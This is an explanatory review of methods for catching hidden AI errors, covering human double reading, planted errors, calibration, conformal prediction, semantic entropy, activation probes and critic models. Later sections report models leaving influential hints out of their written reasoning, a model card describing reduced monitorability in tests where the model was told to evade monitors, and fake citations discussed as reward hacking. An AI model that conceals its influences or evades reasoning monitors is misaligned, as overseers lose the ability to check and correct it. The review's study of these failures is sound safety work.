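A second person who judges the same case may notice what the first one missed. Individuals who had seen the evidence were right on 75 per cent of the 280 difficult sentences, and a majority vote was right on 84.5 per cent. If five people were each right 75 per cent of the time and made their mistakes independently, their majority would be right about 90 per cent of the time. The shortfall suggests that some sentences misled many people, and a vote on those sentences only makes the wrong answer seem more reliable.

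Votes are expensive. Participants with the evidence rated about 15 sentences an hour, so five ratings of one sentence took 20 minutes of work.

In medicine, two readers often judge an image and a third settles disagreements. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening* tested an AI as one of the two readers for photographs of the back of the eye. This needed much less human reading than using two people, with comparable accuracy in selected settings. But the third reader sees only disagreements, so nobody checks the image again if the AI and the person both miss the same damage.

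The readers must also be independent in practice. *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading* notes that the second reader could look up the first reader's opinion in the routine mammography screening it drew on. A reassuring first opinion could make her overlook more of the tumours that the first reader missed, as in the earlier example.

Disagreements take time to settle. In *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs*, an AI checked 25,104 X-rays that radiologists had already reported. It disagreed with the report on 5,289 of them, and the hospitals' radiologists eventually confirmed 35 clinically relevant misses, so someone had to review about 150 disagreements for each miss. In this study the AI was checking people, but a person checking an AI could raise just as many false objections.

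### Training in AI literacy

Physicians in the first Pakistani trial did much worse when the advice contained deliberate errors, even though they had all taken a training course. Because the trial had no untrained group, it can't show whether they would have done even worse without the course.

A course that only warns people about AI mistakes mainly makes them more willing to override the AI. To tell wrong outputs from right ones, they need to know where a particular system fails. In one set of conversations, Xu and colleagues found that people caught attempts at social manipulation that the model missed, such as steering a researcher towards giving her email address, while the model caught technical threats that people missed, such as suspicious links. Someone who knew this could concentrate on manipulation, though a new version of the model might fail differently.

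Training people in the task itself may help more. Jain and colleagues' participants raised their unaided accuracy on all the sentences from 75 to 83 per cent as they gained practice. The comparison wasn't randomised, so practice may not explain the whole increase. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) argues that the usual experiments hinder this kind of learning and so keep people from adapting how they work with the AI. If so, the meta-analyses may underestimate what experienced teams can do.

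### Planting errors in ordinary work

Airport security can measure how often reviewers catch something they almost never see. Screeners search X-ray images of passengers' bags for weapons and bombs. In threat image projection, software occasionally inserts a fictitious threat into the image of a real bag. After the screener decides, the software notifies her that the threat was fictitious and records whether she found it. If she flags a bag without a fictitious threat, she has to treat it as a real alarm. Over time, the records give a detection rate for each screener, which couldn't be calculated from real threats because they are far too rare.

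The planted threats also make targets less rare. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers looked for tools in cluttered images. They missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30 per cent when only 1 per cent did. People who rarely find a target tend to stop looking sooner and to need more evidence before deciding that they have seen one.

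The same method could in principle work for AI outputs. Suppose the ideal reviewer in the earlier table works with a system that is wrong 0.5 per cent of the time. Planting about 15 errors among every 1,000 real outputs would raise the error rate she faces to 2 per cent, which would raise her detection rate from 10 to 40 per cent. She would then catch an average of 2 of the 5 real errors instead of 0.5. But she would also override about 50 correct outputs instead of 4, which is roughly 30 extra false overrides for each extra error caught.

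An airport will accept that, because searching a bag takes minutes and a bomb can kill everyone on board. In the table, a missed error is only about 13 times as bad as a false override, so planting errors would do more harm than good if it only made the reviewer more suspicious. To help, it would also have to make her look more carefully, or else correct a threshold that had drifted too high.

The planted errors would also have to resemble real ones. Security experts know roughly what guns and bombs look like, but a hospital knows only the AI errors that someone has noticed. If it plants copies of those, its reviewers may score well while missing subtler errors. Whoever plants an error must also first be sure that the original output was right.

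The hospital would have to withdraw each planted error before anyone acted on it. This is easy while a bag is still in the machine, but much harder when a report goes straight to another ward or when an AI agent sends a payment as soon as the reviewer approves it.

Estimating each reviewer's detection rate also requires many planted errors. If a reviewer catches 12 of 20, her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 39 to 78 per cent.

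### Which hidden errors a new procedure can reach

Working independently helps only if the reviewer has evidence of her own. The table applies this to the four kinds of hidden error described at the beginning. The last column covers drug forecasts, whether or not the outcome ever exposes their errors.

| Procedure | Invented citation | Tumour missed on a night shift | Drug forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
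| Judging first | If the lawyer researches the law herself | If the doctor can read the scan well enough | No |
| Splitting the task | If someone has the job of looking up the ruling | If the scan goes to someone skilled | No |
| Second reader | If that reader looks up the ruling | If a radiologist is available in time | No |
| AI-literacy training | If it leads the lawyer to check | Hardly, without training in reading scans | No |
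| Planted errors | If they keep up the habit of checking | If the doctor has the skill but has stopped looking carefully | No |

Two doctors could each predict whether a patient will respond to a drug before seeing the AI's forecast. If they disagreed, that would be a useful sign of uncertainty, but agreement wouldn't show that they were right, because neither has seen the patient's response and both may have read the same textbooks.

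The hospital could still use planted errors to test the doctors' review. If it secretly reversed some forecasts and doctors accepted those as often as the others, it would know that their approval was no safeguard. It would have to restore the real forecasts before anyone prescribed.

### How jurors judge a radiologist who disagrees with AI

A radiologist who overrides an AI may have to defend that decision in court. In *The Radiologist-AI Workflow and the Risk of Medical Malpractice Claims* (2026), Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues gave 282 mock jurors a hypothetical case about a 50-year-old with sudden neurological symptoms. An AI correctly flagged the patient's brain scan as abnormal, but the radiologist saw no bleeding. The patient then received a clot-dissolving drug, which is dangerous when there is bleeding, and suffered irreversible brain damage.

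Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports how jurors judged a radiologist under different review procedures. In one version, he read the scan only once, after the AI had flagged it. In another, he read it before seeing the AI's result and again afterwards. Jurors were almost 50 per cent more likely to side with the patient in the first version.

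The radiologist made the same mistake in both versions, so the jurors were responding to how he had worked. Their response gives radiologists a reason to judge the scan before seeing the AI's output, even if this takes longer. The experiment doesn't show that reading twice catches more bleeds, and a radiologist who mainly wanted legal protection might only glance at the scan the first time.

According to AJMC (2026), nobody yet knows whether reading the images twice would also protect a radiologist from liability when the AI misses the abnormality. In an earlier experiment by the same team, the AI and the radiologist both missed a brain bleed. Half the jurors sided with the patient, but only a third did when they knew how often the AI's negative results were wrong (Brown University, *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, 2025).

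All these cases involve a bleed that the radiologist missed. If he fears being sued for dismissing a correct warning, he may start accepting warnings that he has good reason to think are false. A stroke patient without a bleed could then miss out on a drug that would have helped.

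## Tests of statistical methods that flag doubtful outputs

A system could mark the outputs most likely to contain errors that users can't see, as the traffic light in Qazi and colleagues' trial did. The system might show a percentage, refuse to answer, list several possible answers or refer the case to a person. Each of these requires a number that tends to be higher when the output is right. An image classifier, a program that sorts images into categories, already produces a probability for each category. Developers can get such a number from a language model by asking it to state its confidence, looking up the probabilities it gave to the words it wrote, or asking the same question several times and comparing the answers.

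Statistical methods that flag doubtful outputs can't show that a particular output is wrong. They sort outputs into groups with higher and lower error rates, and the unflagged group still contains errors. Users are unlikely to question unflagged outputs, so the error rate among them matters more than how many errors the method flags.

### Whether stated confidence matches results

To check a system's calibration, a tester groups its past outputs by stated confidence and counts how many in each group were right. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra this way on open mathematical problems in geometric analysis. The model chose problems that it gave itself at least a 50 per cent chance of solving, stated a probability for each, and then tried to solve them. The researchers removed problems that already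 had solutions or had faulty wording, which left 87.

| Stated chance of success | Problems | Average stated chance | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 2 (4.8%) |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 1 (5.3%) |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 3 (17.6%) |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 3 (37.5%) |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0 |

The expected calibration error is the average gap between the stated chance and the share solved, weighted by the number of problems in each row. Here it is 51 percentage points. The model's estimates implied that it would solve about 54 problems, but it solved 9.

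The estimates still contained some information. In a random pair of one solved and one unsolved problem, the solved one had the higher estimate about 71 per cent of the time, counting ties as half. This measure, called AUROC, is 50 per cent for random scores and 100 per cent for a perfect ranking. But the model failed to solve 13 of the 17 problems that it rated at 75 per cent or higher.

Good calibration doesn't guarantee good ranking, because a system could attach the same accurate percentage to every output. Developers can often correct calibration afterwards, for example by displaying 5 per cent wherever this model gave 55. This makes the percentages more accurate but keeps the problems in the same order, so errors are no easier to find.

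This was a severe test because the model was forecasting its success on unsolved problems and, by keeping only those it rated highly, probably selected many whose difficulty it had underestimated. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 language models 200 multiple-choice questions and asked for an answer and the probability that it was right. It used the Brier score, the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. Someone who guesses at random among four options and always says 25 per cent would score 0.1875 on average.

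The best models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 0.103 (lower is better). A human volunteer with internet access and a minute per question scored about the same, 0.105. Five of the 15 models did worse than the guesser, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367. A quarter of the questions were practically unanswerable, such as the colour of a kiosk on a Madrid street corner on a particular day. A model may identify such questions as unanswerable more easily than it detects a plausible mistake about a drug dose.

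Training may be part of the problem. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) cites work by Xie and colleagues suggesting that models trained to imitate examples tend to be calibrated, while training that rewards good answers makes them overconfident. In the paper's own narrow test, which involved judging an author's age, the confidence stated by five of six leading models was either unrelated to whether the answer was right or tended to be higher when it was wrong. Average confidence differed greatly between models, so a high number mostly reflected which model the user had asked.

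### Answering only above a threshold

In selective prediction, the system answers only when its confidence reaches a chosen threshold. Coverage is the share of cases it answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers.

| Confidence required | Cases answered | Wrong answers | Error rate among answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |
| 70% | 800 | 50 | 6.3% |
| 90% | 500 | 15 | 3% |

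The risk–coverage curve plots the error rate against coverage. In this example, the error rate falls from 10 per cent when the system answers everything to 3 per cent when it answers half. If the system's confidence were unrelated to its accuracy, the curve would be flat. A hospital that chose the strictest threshold would have to handle 500 cases without the system's help, and 15 of the system's 500 answers would still be wrong but not flagged.

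Results for real models vary widely. The first three rows below come from *Concurrent Criterion Validation of a Validity Screen for LLM Confidence Signals* (2026). The other rows are calculated from counts in *Performance of the Large Language Models on the Chinese National Nurse Licensure Examination*, which asked older models to rate their confidence out of 10.

| Model and outputs kept | Wrong among all outputs | Wrong among those kept |
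|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, most confident 30% | 7.3% | 1.3% |
| GPT-5.4, most confident 30% | 7.6% | 3.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1, most confident 30% | 14.7% | 44.9% |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro, rated 8 or more | 13.5% | 12.8% |
| GPT-4o, rated 8 or more | 30.0% | 28.9% |

Even in the best result, a confidence threshold would withhold most of the correct answers. For every 1,000 questions, Sonnet 4.6 would keep 300 answers, about 4 of them wrong, and withhold 700, about 630 of them right. DeepSeek-R1 was most often wrong when it was most confident, so a threshold would have made its answers much worse. On the nursing exam, the models rated nearly every answer 8 or higher, so the threshold removed almost none of them.

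Success on one test also doesn't guarantee success on another. The preview version of Gemini 3.1 Pro shared first place in *ConfidenceBench*, but Gemini 3.1 Pro had a flat risk–coverage curve in the first of these studies because it was highly confident about almost everything.

A tester can use past results to set an upper limit on the error rate. If she checks 299 randomly chosen outputs above the threshold and finds no errors, she can say with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than 1 per cent of such outputs are wrong. If she finds one error, she needs 473 outputs to reach the same conclusion. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) also requires a minimum coverage. Without one, a system could meet the limit by withholding nearly all its outputs.

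The limit is too low if the tester overlooks errors, and it applies only to cases like those she checked. *Reliability-Audited Explainable AI for Multi-Class Skin-Lesion Triage* (Shakir, Al-Imareen and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier developed mainly on images from dermatoscopes, magnifying instruments that doctors hold against the skin, and then tested on smartphone photographs. Its macro-F1, a performance measure that weights every lesion type equally, fell from 74 to 55 per cent. The system accepted a smaller share of the photographs, as it should when images are unfamiliar. But its confidence also became less well calibrated, so a threshold chosen on the original images could let through more errors than expected.

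Withholding an answer also affects what clinicians do. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) reports an experiment in which 259 clinicians worked without AI, with all its predictions, or with potentially harmful predictions withheld. The researchers used the true diagnoses to decide which predictions to withhold, so their filter was more accurate than any a hospital could build. Withholding predictions reduced the harm from automation bias overall, but clinicians missed more conditions that were present (false negatives). They may have taken a missing prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong, which would be an omission error caused by the safeguard.

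### Sending cases to the AI or to a person

Learned deferral also chooses who decides each case. In *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026) describe the ideal rule as sending a case to the person whenever she is at least as likely as the AI to be right. The system has to learn both probabilities from past cases, which the person may have judged when she was rested or had more time.

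Suppose a radiologist reads a certain kind of scan correctly 90 per cent of the time in the morning, and the AI does so 85 per cent of the time. A rule based on these results sends those scans to her. If fatigue lowers her accuracy to 80 per cent by evening, the rule still sends them to her, and she makes 20 errors per 100 scans where the AI would make 15. A drop of this size is realistic. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists who correctly cleared 82.7 per cent of healthy mammograms early in the morning but 71.7 per cent late in the morning.

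One study tested a way to account for changes in a radiologist's skill, using chest X-rays and a simulated radiologist whose accuracy drifted over the working week. A rule that assumed constant skill reached an average AUROC of 79.2 per cent, while one that also used the time and her recent results reached about 84 per cent. The researchers exaggerated the drift to distinguish the methods, and no real radiologist took part, so the size of the gain in a hospital is unknown.

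The system gets data on a person's accuracy only from the cases it sends to her, and only if someone later verifies her answers. If it rates her as unreliable and stops sending her cases, it gets no data that could show she has recovered. Mou and colleagues suggest still sending her occasional cases to check. Deferral may also change her accuracy. If a radiologist now receives only difficult scans, her record on ordinary ones will probably overstate how accurate she is.

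A simpler rule, which Jain and colleagues used for checking facts, sends a person whatever the AI is least confident about, so she never sees its confident errors. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) analyses a similar arrangement between two models and shows that it can fail when the second model does even worse than the first on the difficult cases, or when conditions change so that confidence no longer reflects accuracy. A person could also struggle with the difficult cases. In the earlier example, faint tumours were hard for both the program and the radiologist, so the AI's low confidence is no evidence that she will do better.

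### Prediction sets

Conformal prediction expresses doubt by returning several possible answers. For a program that reads chest scans, it works as follows.

1. The hospital collects n scans that the developers did not use in training and whose right labels it knows. Here n = 999.
2. It gives each scan a score, for example 1 minus the probability that the program assigned to the right label. High scores mean that the program did badly.
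3. It chooses an acceptable miss rate α and takes the ceil((n + 1)(1 − α))-th smallest score as the threshold, where "ceil" means rounding up. With α = 0.05, this is 1,000 × 0.95 = 950, so the threshold is the 950th smallest score.
4. For each new scan, the program scores every possible label in the same way and returns all labels with scores at or below the threshold.

With a threshold of 0.85, the program returns every label with a probability of at least 15 per cent. If a patient's probabilities are 60 per cent for pneumonia, 25 for heart failure, 10 for lung cancer and 5 for no disease, it returns pneumonia and heart failure.

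The guarantee depends on the new scan and the 999 earlier ones being exchangeable, which means that every ordering of the 1,000 is equally likely. The new scan's score for its right label is then equally likely to fall in any of the 1,000 places in the ranking. It therefore has at least a 95 per cent chance of being among the first 950, in which case the set contains the right label. This holds even for a poor model, though its sets must be larger.

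The 95 per cent is an average over new scans and over the possible samples of 999. Once the hospital has calculated its threshold from one sample, the true figure will usually lie between about 93.5 and 96.5 per cent. The guarantee does not mean that a particular patient's set has a 95 per cent chance of containing the right label. For example, if sets contain the right label for 98 per cent of ordinary patients but only 68 per cent of the tenth who have a rare condition, the average is still 95 per cent.

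The guarantee does not apply separately to single-label sets either. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 sets lack the right label, and that 40 of those 50 are among the 600 sets with only one label. Then 6.7 per cent of the outputs that look most certain are wrong, compared with 5 per cent of all sets. The hospital can calculate separate thresholds for groups it knows about, but at α = 0.05 each group needs at least 19 scans, and many more for a stable result.

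The guarantee also no longer holds when conditions change. If a new scanner produces blurrier images and 12 per cent of the right labels now score above the old threshold, the sets contain the right label only 88 per cent of the time. Sets can also become less useful. Shakir and colleagues found that theirs were less efficient on smartphone photographs, which generally means that the sets list more diagnoses and so narrow the choice less.

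The drug forecast has only two labels, response and no response, and an uncertain model returns both. *Toward uncertainty-aware clinical decision support for treatment response prediction in metastatic NSCLC*, a study of lung cancer treatment, interprets this result as meaning that the measurements don't settle the question, not that the drug will fail. That is useful to know, but the doctor still has to decide what to prescribe. Another problem is that the calibration cases include only patients who received the drug, since the hospital doesn't know how others would have responded. Doctors chose those patients for a reason, so the next patient may not be exchangeable with them.

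Experiments with people have produced conflicting results. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) asked 450 people to name objects they had seen for about a fifth of a second, identify emotions in online comments, or say what kind of thing a name referred to. Some had no help, some always saw the model's three most likely labels, and some saw conformal sets. The two kinds of list contained the right label about equally often. People did best with conformal sets on all three tasks, which suggests they benefited from the shorter lists and from seeing when the model was unsure.

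On two of the tasks, the model alone did better than people with its help. For emotions, its first choice was right 67.2 per cent of the time, while people with conformal sets scored 59.1 per cent. People chose a label from the set 92 per cent of the time, about as often as the set contained the right one. The similar rates don't show that people judged well when to rely on the set, because they could have chosen labels outside it in the wrong cases.

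*Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (2024), another experiment with 600 people, found that conformal sets led to lower accuracy than fixed-length lists on images similar to the model's training data. *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* reports that conformal sets reliably included the right category of cell abnormality but often added categories that experts would consider unlikely.

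In *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue that the difficulty arises because it is unclear how a coverage guarantee relates to what a decision maker needs. In the chest-scan example, the prediction set leaves out lung cancer because its probability is only 10 per cent. A doctor who saw that probability, and could trust it, would order further tests.

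### Errors that stay the same when the question is repeated

Language models can word the same answer in many ways, so a list of fixed labels often doesn't suit them. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) proposed asking a model the same question several times and measuring how much the meaning of its answers varies. The method is meant to detect confabulations, which are wrong answers that change arbitrarily from one attempt to the next. In one of their examples, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes gives the right protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, G12D.

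The method samples ten answers and puts two in the same group if each implies the other. It then computes the entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the share of answers in each group. If six answers are G12C and four are G12D, the entropy is 0.97 bits. If all ten are in one group, the entropy is zero.

Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy averaged an AUROC of 79 per cent, compared with 69 per cent for a version that ignored meaning. Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers are wrong, and a system with an AUROC of 79 per cent flags the 200 most suspicious. Under the bell-curve model used earlier, it would catch about 56 of the errors. The other 44 would remain among the 800 unflagged answers, giving those answers an error rate of 5.5 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for the full set.

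Some flags are false alarms. In one case, the method treated "1998" and "1 October 1998" as different answers to a question about when a television service began. The method also takes about ten times as much computation as generating one answer, plus the comparisons, according to *Comparing Uncertainty Measurement and Mitigation Methods for Large Language Models* (2025).

The main gap is one that Farquhar and colleagues acknowledged themselves. If a model has learned a common misconception, it may give the same wrong answer every time, and the entropy is then as low as for a correct answer. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) tried the method on TruthfulQA, a test built around questions that people often get wrong. The AUROC was 58 per cent, not much better than chance. (Classifiers that read the model's internal activations did better, and the next section covers them.)

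A model that checks its own answers struggles with the same questions it finds hard to answer. In *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026), Qwen-7B, a small model, judged whether its answers were right. When it withheld the fifth of its answers it was least confident in, 27 per cent of the rest were wrong on a science test and nearly 40 per cent on TruthfulQA.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied these repeated errors directly in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They called an error self-consistent if a model's main answer and 15 further samples all had the same wrong meaning. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 82 to 92 per cent for errors that varied, but 36 to 54 per cent for self-consistent ones.

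That collapse follows almost automatically from how the errors were defined, since a method that looks for disagreement can't flag answers chosen because they agree. The results for other methods are more informative. When a model judged whether its own answer was true, the AUROC was between 67 and 85 per cent for varying errors and between 53 and 75 per cent for self-consistent ones.

Tan and colleagues also compared models of different sizes from the Qwen and Llama families. Larger models made far fewer varying errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. For example, if a small model makes 200 errors and a larger one makes only 80, but each makes 50 self-consistent errors, the share that repeated questions can't expose rises from 25 to 63 per cent. The models tested had at most 72 billion parameters and answered trivia and science questions,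 so the trend may not hold for the largest current systems.

*Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* recommends semantic entropy as a safety gate in clinical work. It could catch confabulations, but a low score shouldn't be enough to clear an answer for use. In *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning*, researchers gave models clinical questions designed to defeat routine reasoning and estimated the models' confidence from how often their repeated answers agreed. Even the best models they tested, including OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, were overconfident by this measure.

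A doctor who doubts a chatbot's answer may try an informal version of the method by asking again. If the answer changes, she has good reason to look it up. If the model has learned a misconception, she will probably get the same wrong answer and trust it more.

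## Tests of error detection with interpretability tools and second models

If a language model gives the same wrong answer ten times, the user can't find the error by comparing its answers. But the model may still compute wrong answers differently from right ones. Interpretability research studies what happens inside a model, so it could supply evidence that users can't get from the output or their own knowledge. For example, when a chatbot gives a doctor advice, software with access to the model can read the numbers it computed while generating the text, which the doctor doesn't see.

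### Probes that read a model's internal state

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token it computes long lists of numbers called activations. A linear probe is a simple classifier that takes one of these lists as its input.

1. They have the model answer many questions and label each answer right or wrong.
2. They record the activations, h, at a chosen point in the model while it writes each answer.
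3. They choose weights w and a constant b so that sigmoid(w·h + b) comes as close as possible to 1 for wrong answers and 0 for right ones. Here w·h multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results, and sigmoid(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns the total into a number between 0 and 1.
4. For a new answer, they record h, apply the same formula and flag the answer if the result is above a threshold.

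The probe contains no facts about medicine or law. It works only if right and wrong answers already differ in the activations.

Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes to flag invented names, dates and citations while a model is still writing. They also trained a stronger version that adds adjustable weights to the model, which can slightly change what it writes. The table shows the share of errors each method caught in text from Llama-3.3-70B when set to wrongly flag 10 per cent of correct items.

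| What the model wrote | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | Probe with added weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | 39% | 65% | 72% |
| Long medical answers | 26% | 65% | 71% |
| Short trivia answers | 55% | 86% | 95% |
| Solutions to maths problems | 40% | 69% | 65% |

The probes did about as well on the medical answers as on the general ones, although the medical prompts were not in their training data. They even worked on maths answers, which usually contain no names or dates for a model to invent.

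Suppose a medical text contains 1,000 names, dates and citations, of which 50 are invented. The stronger probe would flag about 36 of the 50, along with 95 correct items. Only 27 per cent of its flags would be justified, but the share of invented items among those it did not flag would fall from 5 to 1.6 per cent. The probe could be worth using if looking up an item takes seconds. It is less useful for blocking answers automatically, because when Obeso and colleagues had models stop answering whenever the probe flagged an item, reducing errors meaningfully also meant losing about half of the correct answers.

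The answer key was also unreliable. Claude 4 Sonnet labelled the items using web search, and a person who checked 50 labels agreed with 84 per cent of them. In a separate test with planted errors, the labelling system found 81 per cent of the errors and wrongly marked 16 per cent of the unchanged items. At those rates, if one item in ten were invented, most items labelled as invented would be genuine. The true share of invented items was probably higher, since the researchers chose prompts that encourage invention. Items were also labelled as invented if the search found too little information about them, so a probe trained on these labels might partly be detecting obscurity.

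Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, checked for a similar problem. A probe trained on some of the citations written by a small model, Tülu-3-8B, distinguished fake citations from real ones in answers to other questions with an AUROC of 89 per cent. A probe trained to predict question difficulty reached only 52 per cent, so difficulty, at least as he measured it, does not explain the result.

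But a probe trained on ordinary true and false statements did no better than chance on the same citations. Its AUROC was 43 per cent on the citations, compared with 95 per cent on statements like those it had learned from. A hospital therefore can't assume that a probe that works on general knowledge will also catch invented references. The study had a single author and tested one small model, but the detectors in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) also did no better than random guessing on datasets they had not been trained on.

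Even results on the same dataset can conflict. *PARALLAX* (2026) tested 22 detection methods on RAGTruth, a collection of answers that models wrote from supplied documents, and all had AUROCs between 43 and 57 per cent. Yet *Grounding Probes* (2026) reports 89 per cent on RAGTruth for a probe that passes the finished text through a second model and reads that model's activations. Part of that score came from distinguishing types of task with different error rates, but this explains little of the gap, because the probe's AUROC within individual tasks still averaged 86 per cent.

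A probe that ranks answers well can still have the wrong threshold. *HalluScan* (2026) tested six detection methods by applying thresholds from one subject to another. The answers were wrong for 93 per cent of science questions and 2.5 per cent of commonsense questions. Thresholds that suited the science questions were almost useless on the commonsense questions because they flagged far too many answers. Ordinary use is likely to resemble the commonsense questions more than the science questions.

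### When a familiar name switches off caution

Probes may partly detect whether the model recognises the subject of the question. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. In Google's small Gemma 2 models, they found some features that were active almost exclusively on names the model had facts about, and others that were active on names it had no facts about. "Michael Jordan" activated the first kind and "Michael Joordan" the second.

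They then changed the features directly. Strengthening the "unknown" feature made the smallest model refuse nearly all questions about unfamiliar people, films, cities and songs, as well as a question about a famous basketball player. Strengthening the "known" feature made it invent facts about Wilson Brown, a non-existent player it otherwise declined to discuss. These features therefore affect whether the model answers, though the effects were weaker in the larger models.

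In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Anthropic researchers Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. According to IBM's *Anthropic's microscope cracks open the AI black box*, the model declines unfamiliar questions by default, but "known entity" circuits can override this, sometimes wrongly. ht0324's review of the paper gives the example of Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. His name may be familiar enough to switch off the refusal even when the model lacks the fact the user wants, so that it confidently makes up an answer about him.

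A familiar name can make a wrong answer look like ordinary recall, which is a problem for detectors. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) measured this effect. They had Llama-3-8B complete 12,293 factual statements, and it got 8,787 wrong. They blocked the flow of information from the subject's name to the answer. If this changed a wrong answer at least as much as it typically changed right ones, they classed the error as a false association. For example, a model that strongly associates Barack Obama with Chicago might say that he was born there.

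The best probe had an AUROC of 93 per cent for errors without a strong association and 69 per cent for false associations. Under the bell-curve model used earlier, it would catch about 79 per cent of the first kind and 28 per cent of the second at a 10 per cent false alarm rate. False associations made up only 16 per cent of all errors, but 29 per cent of errors on the most popular subjects. Of every 100 answers on those subjects, 52 were right, 34 were errors without a strong association and 14 were false associations. A probe with these detection rates would miss about 17 of the errors, including 10 false associations. Real performance would probably be worse, because a probe trained on both kinds together did less well on errors without a strong association.

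People often ask about common diseases and widely used drugs, so the errors hardest to detect may be more frequent in practice than on tests with many obscure names. Cheang and colleagues also trained the model to decline questions it was likely to get wrong. It then declined 82 per cent of questions that would have led to errors without a strong association, but only 33 per cent of those that would have led to false associations.

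A model can also recognise a name but fail to use what it knows about it. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026), a version of Claude had to choose which of two scientists fitted a description. In 61 per cent of its errors, it answered correctly when asked separately about each of the two facts that would have settled the question. A user who knows which facts matter could catch some errors like these by asking about them one at a time.

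### Whether written reasoning shows what produced the answer

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A user can check each step as they would check an argument, which can expose a mistake even if the steps played no part in producing the answer. Treating the reasoning as a record of what produced the answer is riskier, because the model may leave out something that influenced the answer.

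Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether models' written reasoning mentions what influenced their answers in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured one of the options. When the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. Both models date from early 2025. The method covers only influences that the researchers introduced.

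An omission like this could easily mislead a doctor. Suppose a referral letter says "suspected pneumonia" and the AI diagnoses pneumonia. If the AI's reasoning mentions only the X-ray, the doctor may think it reached that diagnosis independently, when it just followed the letter.

Developers also use automatic monitors to read a model's reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. When OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it warned that this kind of monitoring had become harder. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model card, which reports a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with earlier models. OpenAI says its findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. It also says Astra is less likely overall than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to violate safety and security restrictions.

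The warning shows that developers can't count on readable reasoning as a permanent safeguard. It concerns monitoring for misbehaviour, so it doesn't show that Astra makes more factual errors or that its explanations are less accurate. Gizmodo notes that OpenAI researchers co-wrote a 2025 paper calling this kind of monitoring valuable but "fragile". Several experts told Fortune (2026) that they worried less about Astra than about other companies following its design and eventually building models whose reasoning nobody can read.

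### Second models as critics and debaters

A second model can check an answer without access to the first model's activations. Unlike a probe, it can describe possible faults for a person to consider. McAleese and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained a model called CriticGPT to find errors in computer code. It caught more bugs than paid human reviewers, but it also reported bugs that did not exist. People working with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as it did alone and reported fewer false ones. The reviewers therefore helped mainly by removing false criticisms. Jain and colleagues point out that the reviewers did not help the team outperform the critic.

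A reviewer still has to understand the code to remove a false criticism. A doctor may be unable to dismiss a critic's mistaken objection to a correct diagnosis, and would then wrongly override the diagnosis because of it.

Critic models can miss many errors even when several of them vote. Naboulsi describes a study by Ren and colleagues in which models reached right answers to science problems through invalid shortcuts. A majority vote of three critic models missed 39 per cent of the shortcuts that experts had confirmed. Naboulsi's own checking model looked up citations online. When its searches began to work less well, it failed to confirm some real publications and tended to call them fabricated. A hospital could mistake a fault like that for a sudden rise in errors by the AI being checked.

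A critic that does not search for the cited works can be worse than no critic. Naboulsi trained a simple judge on surface features of citations, such as how many an answer contained, with no information about whether the cited works existed. The judge chose the output of models trained to be helpful assistants over that of their counterparts without that training 86 per cent of the time, even though the assistants fabricated citations far more often when asked for sources.

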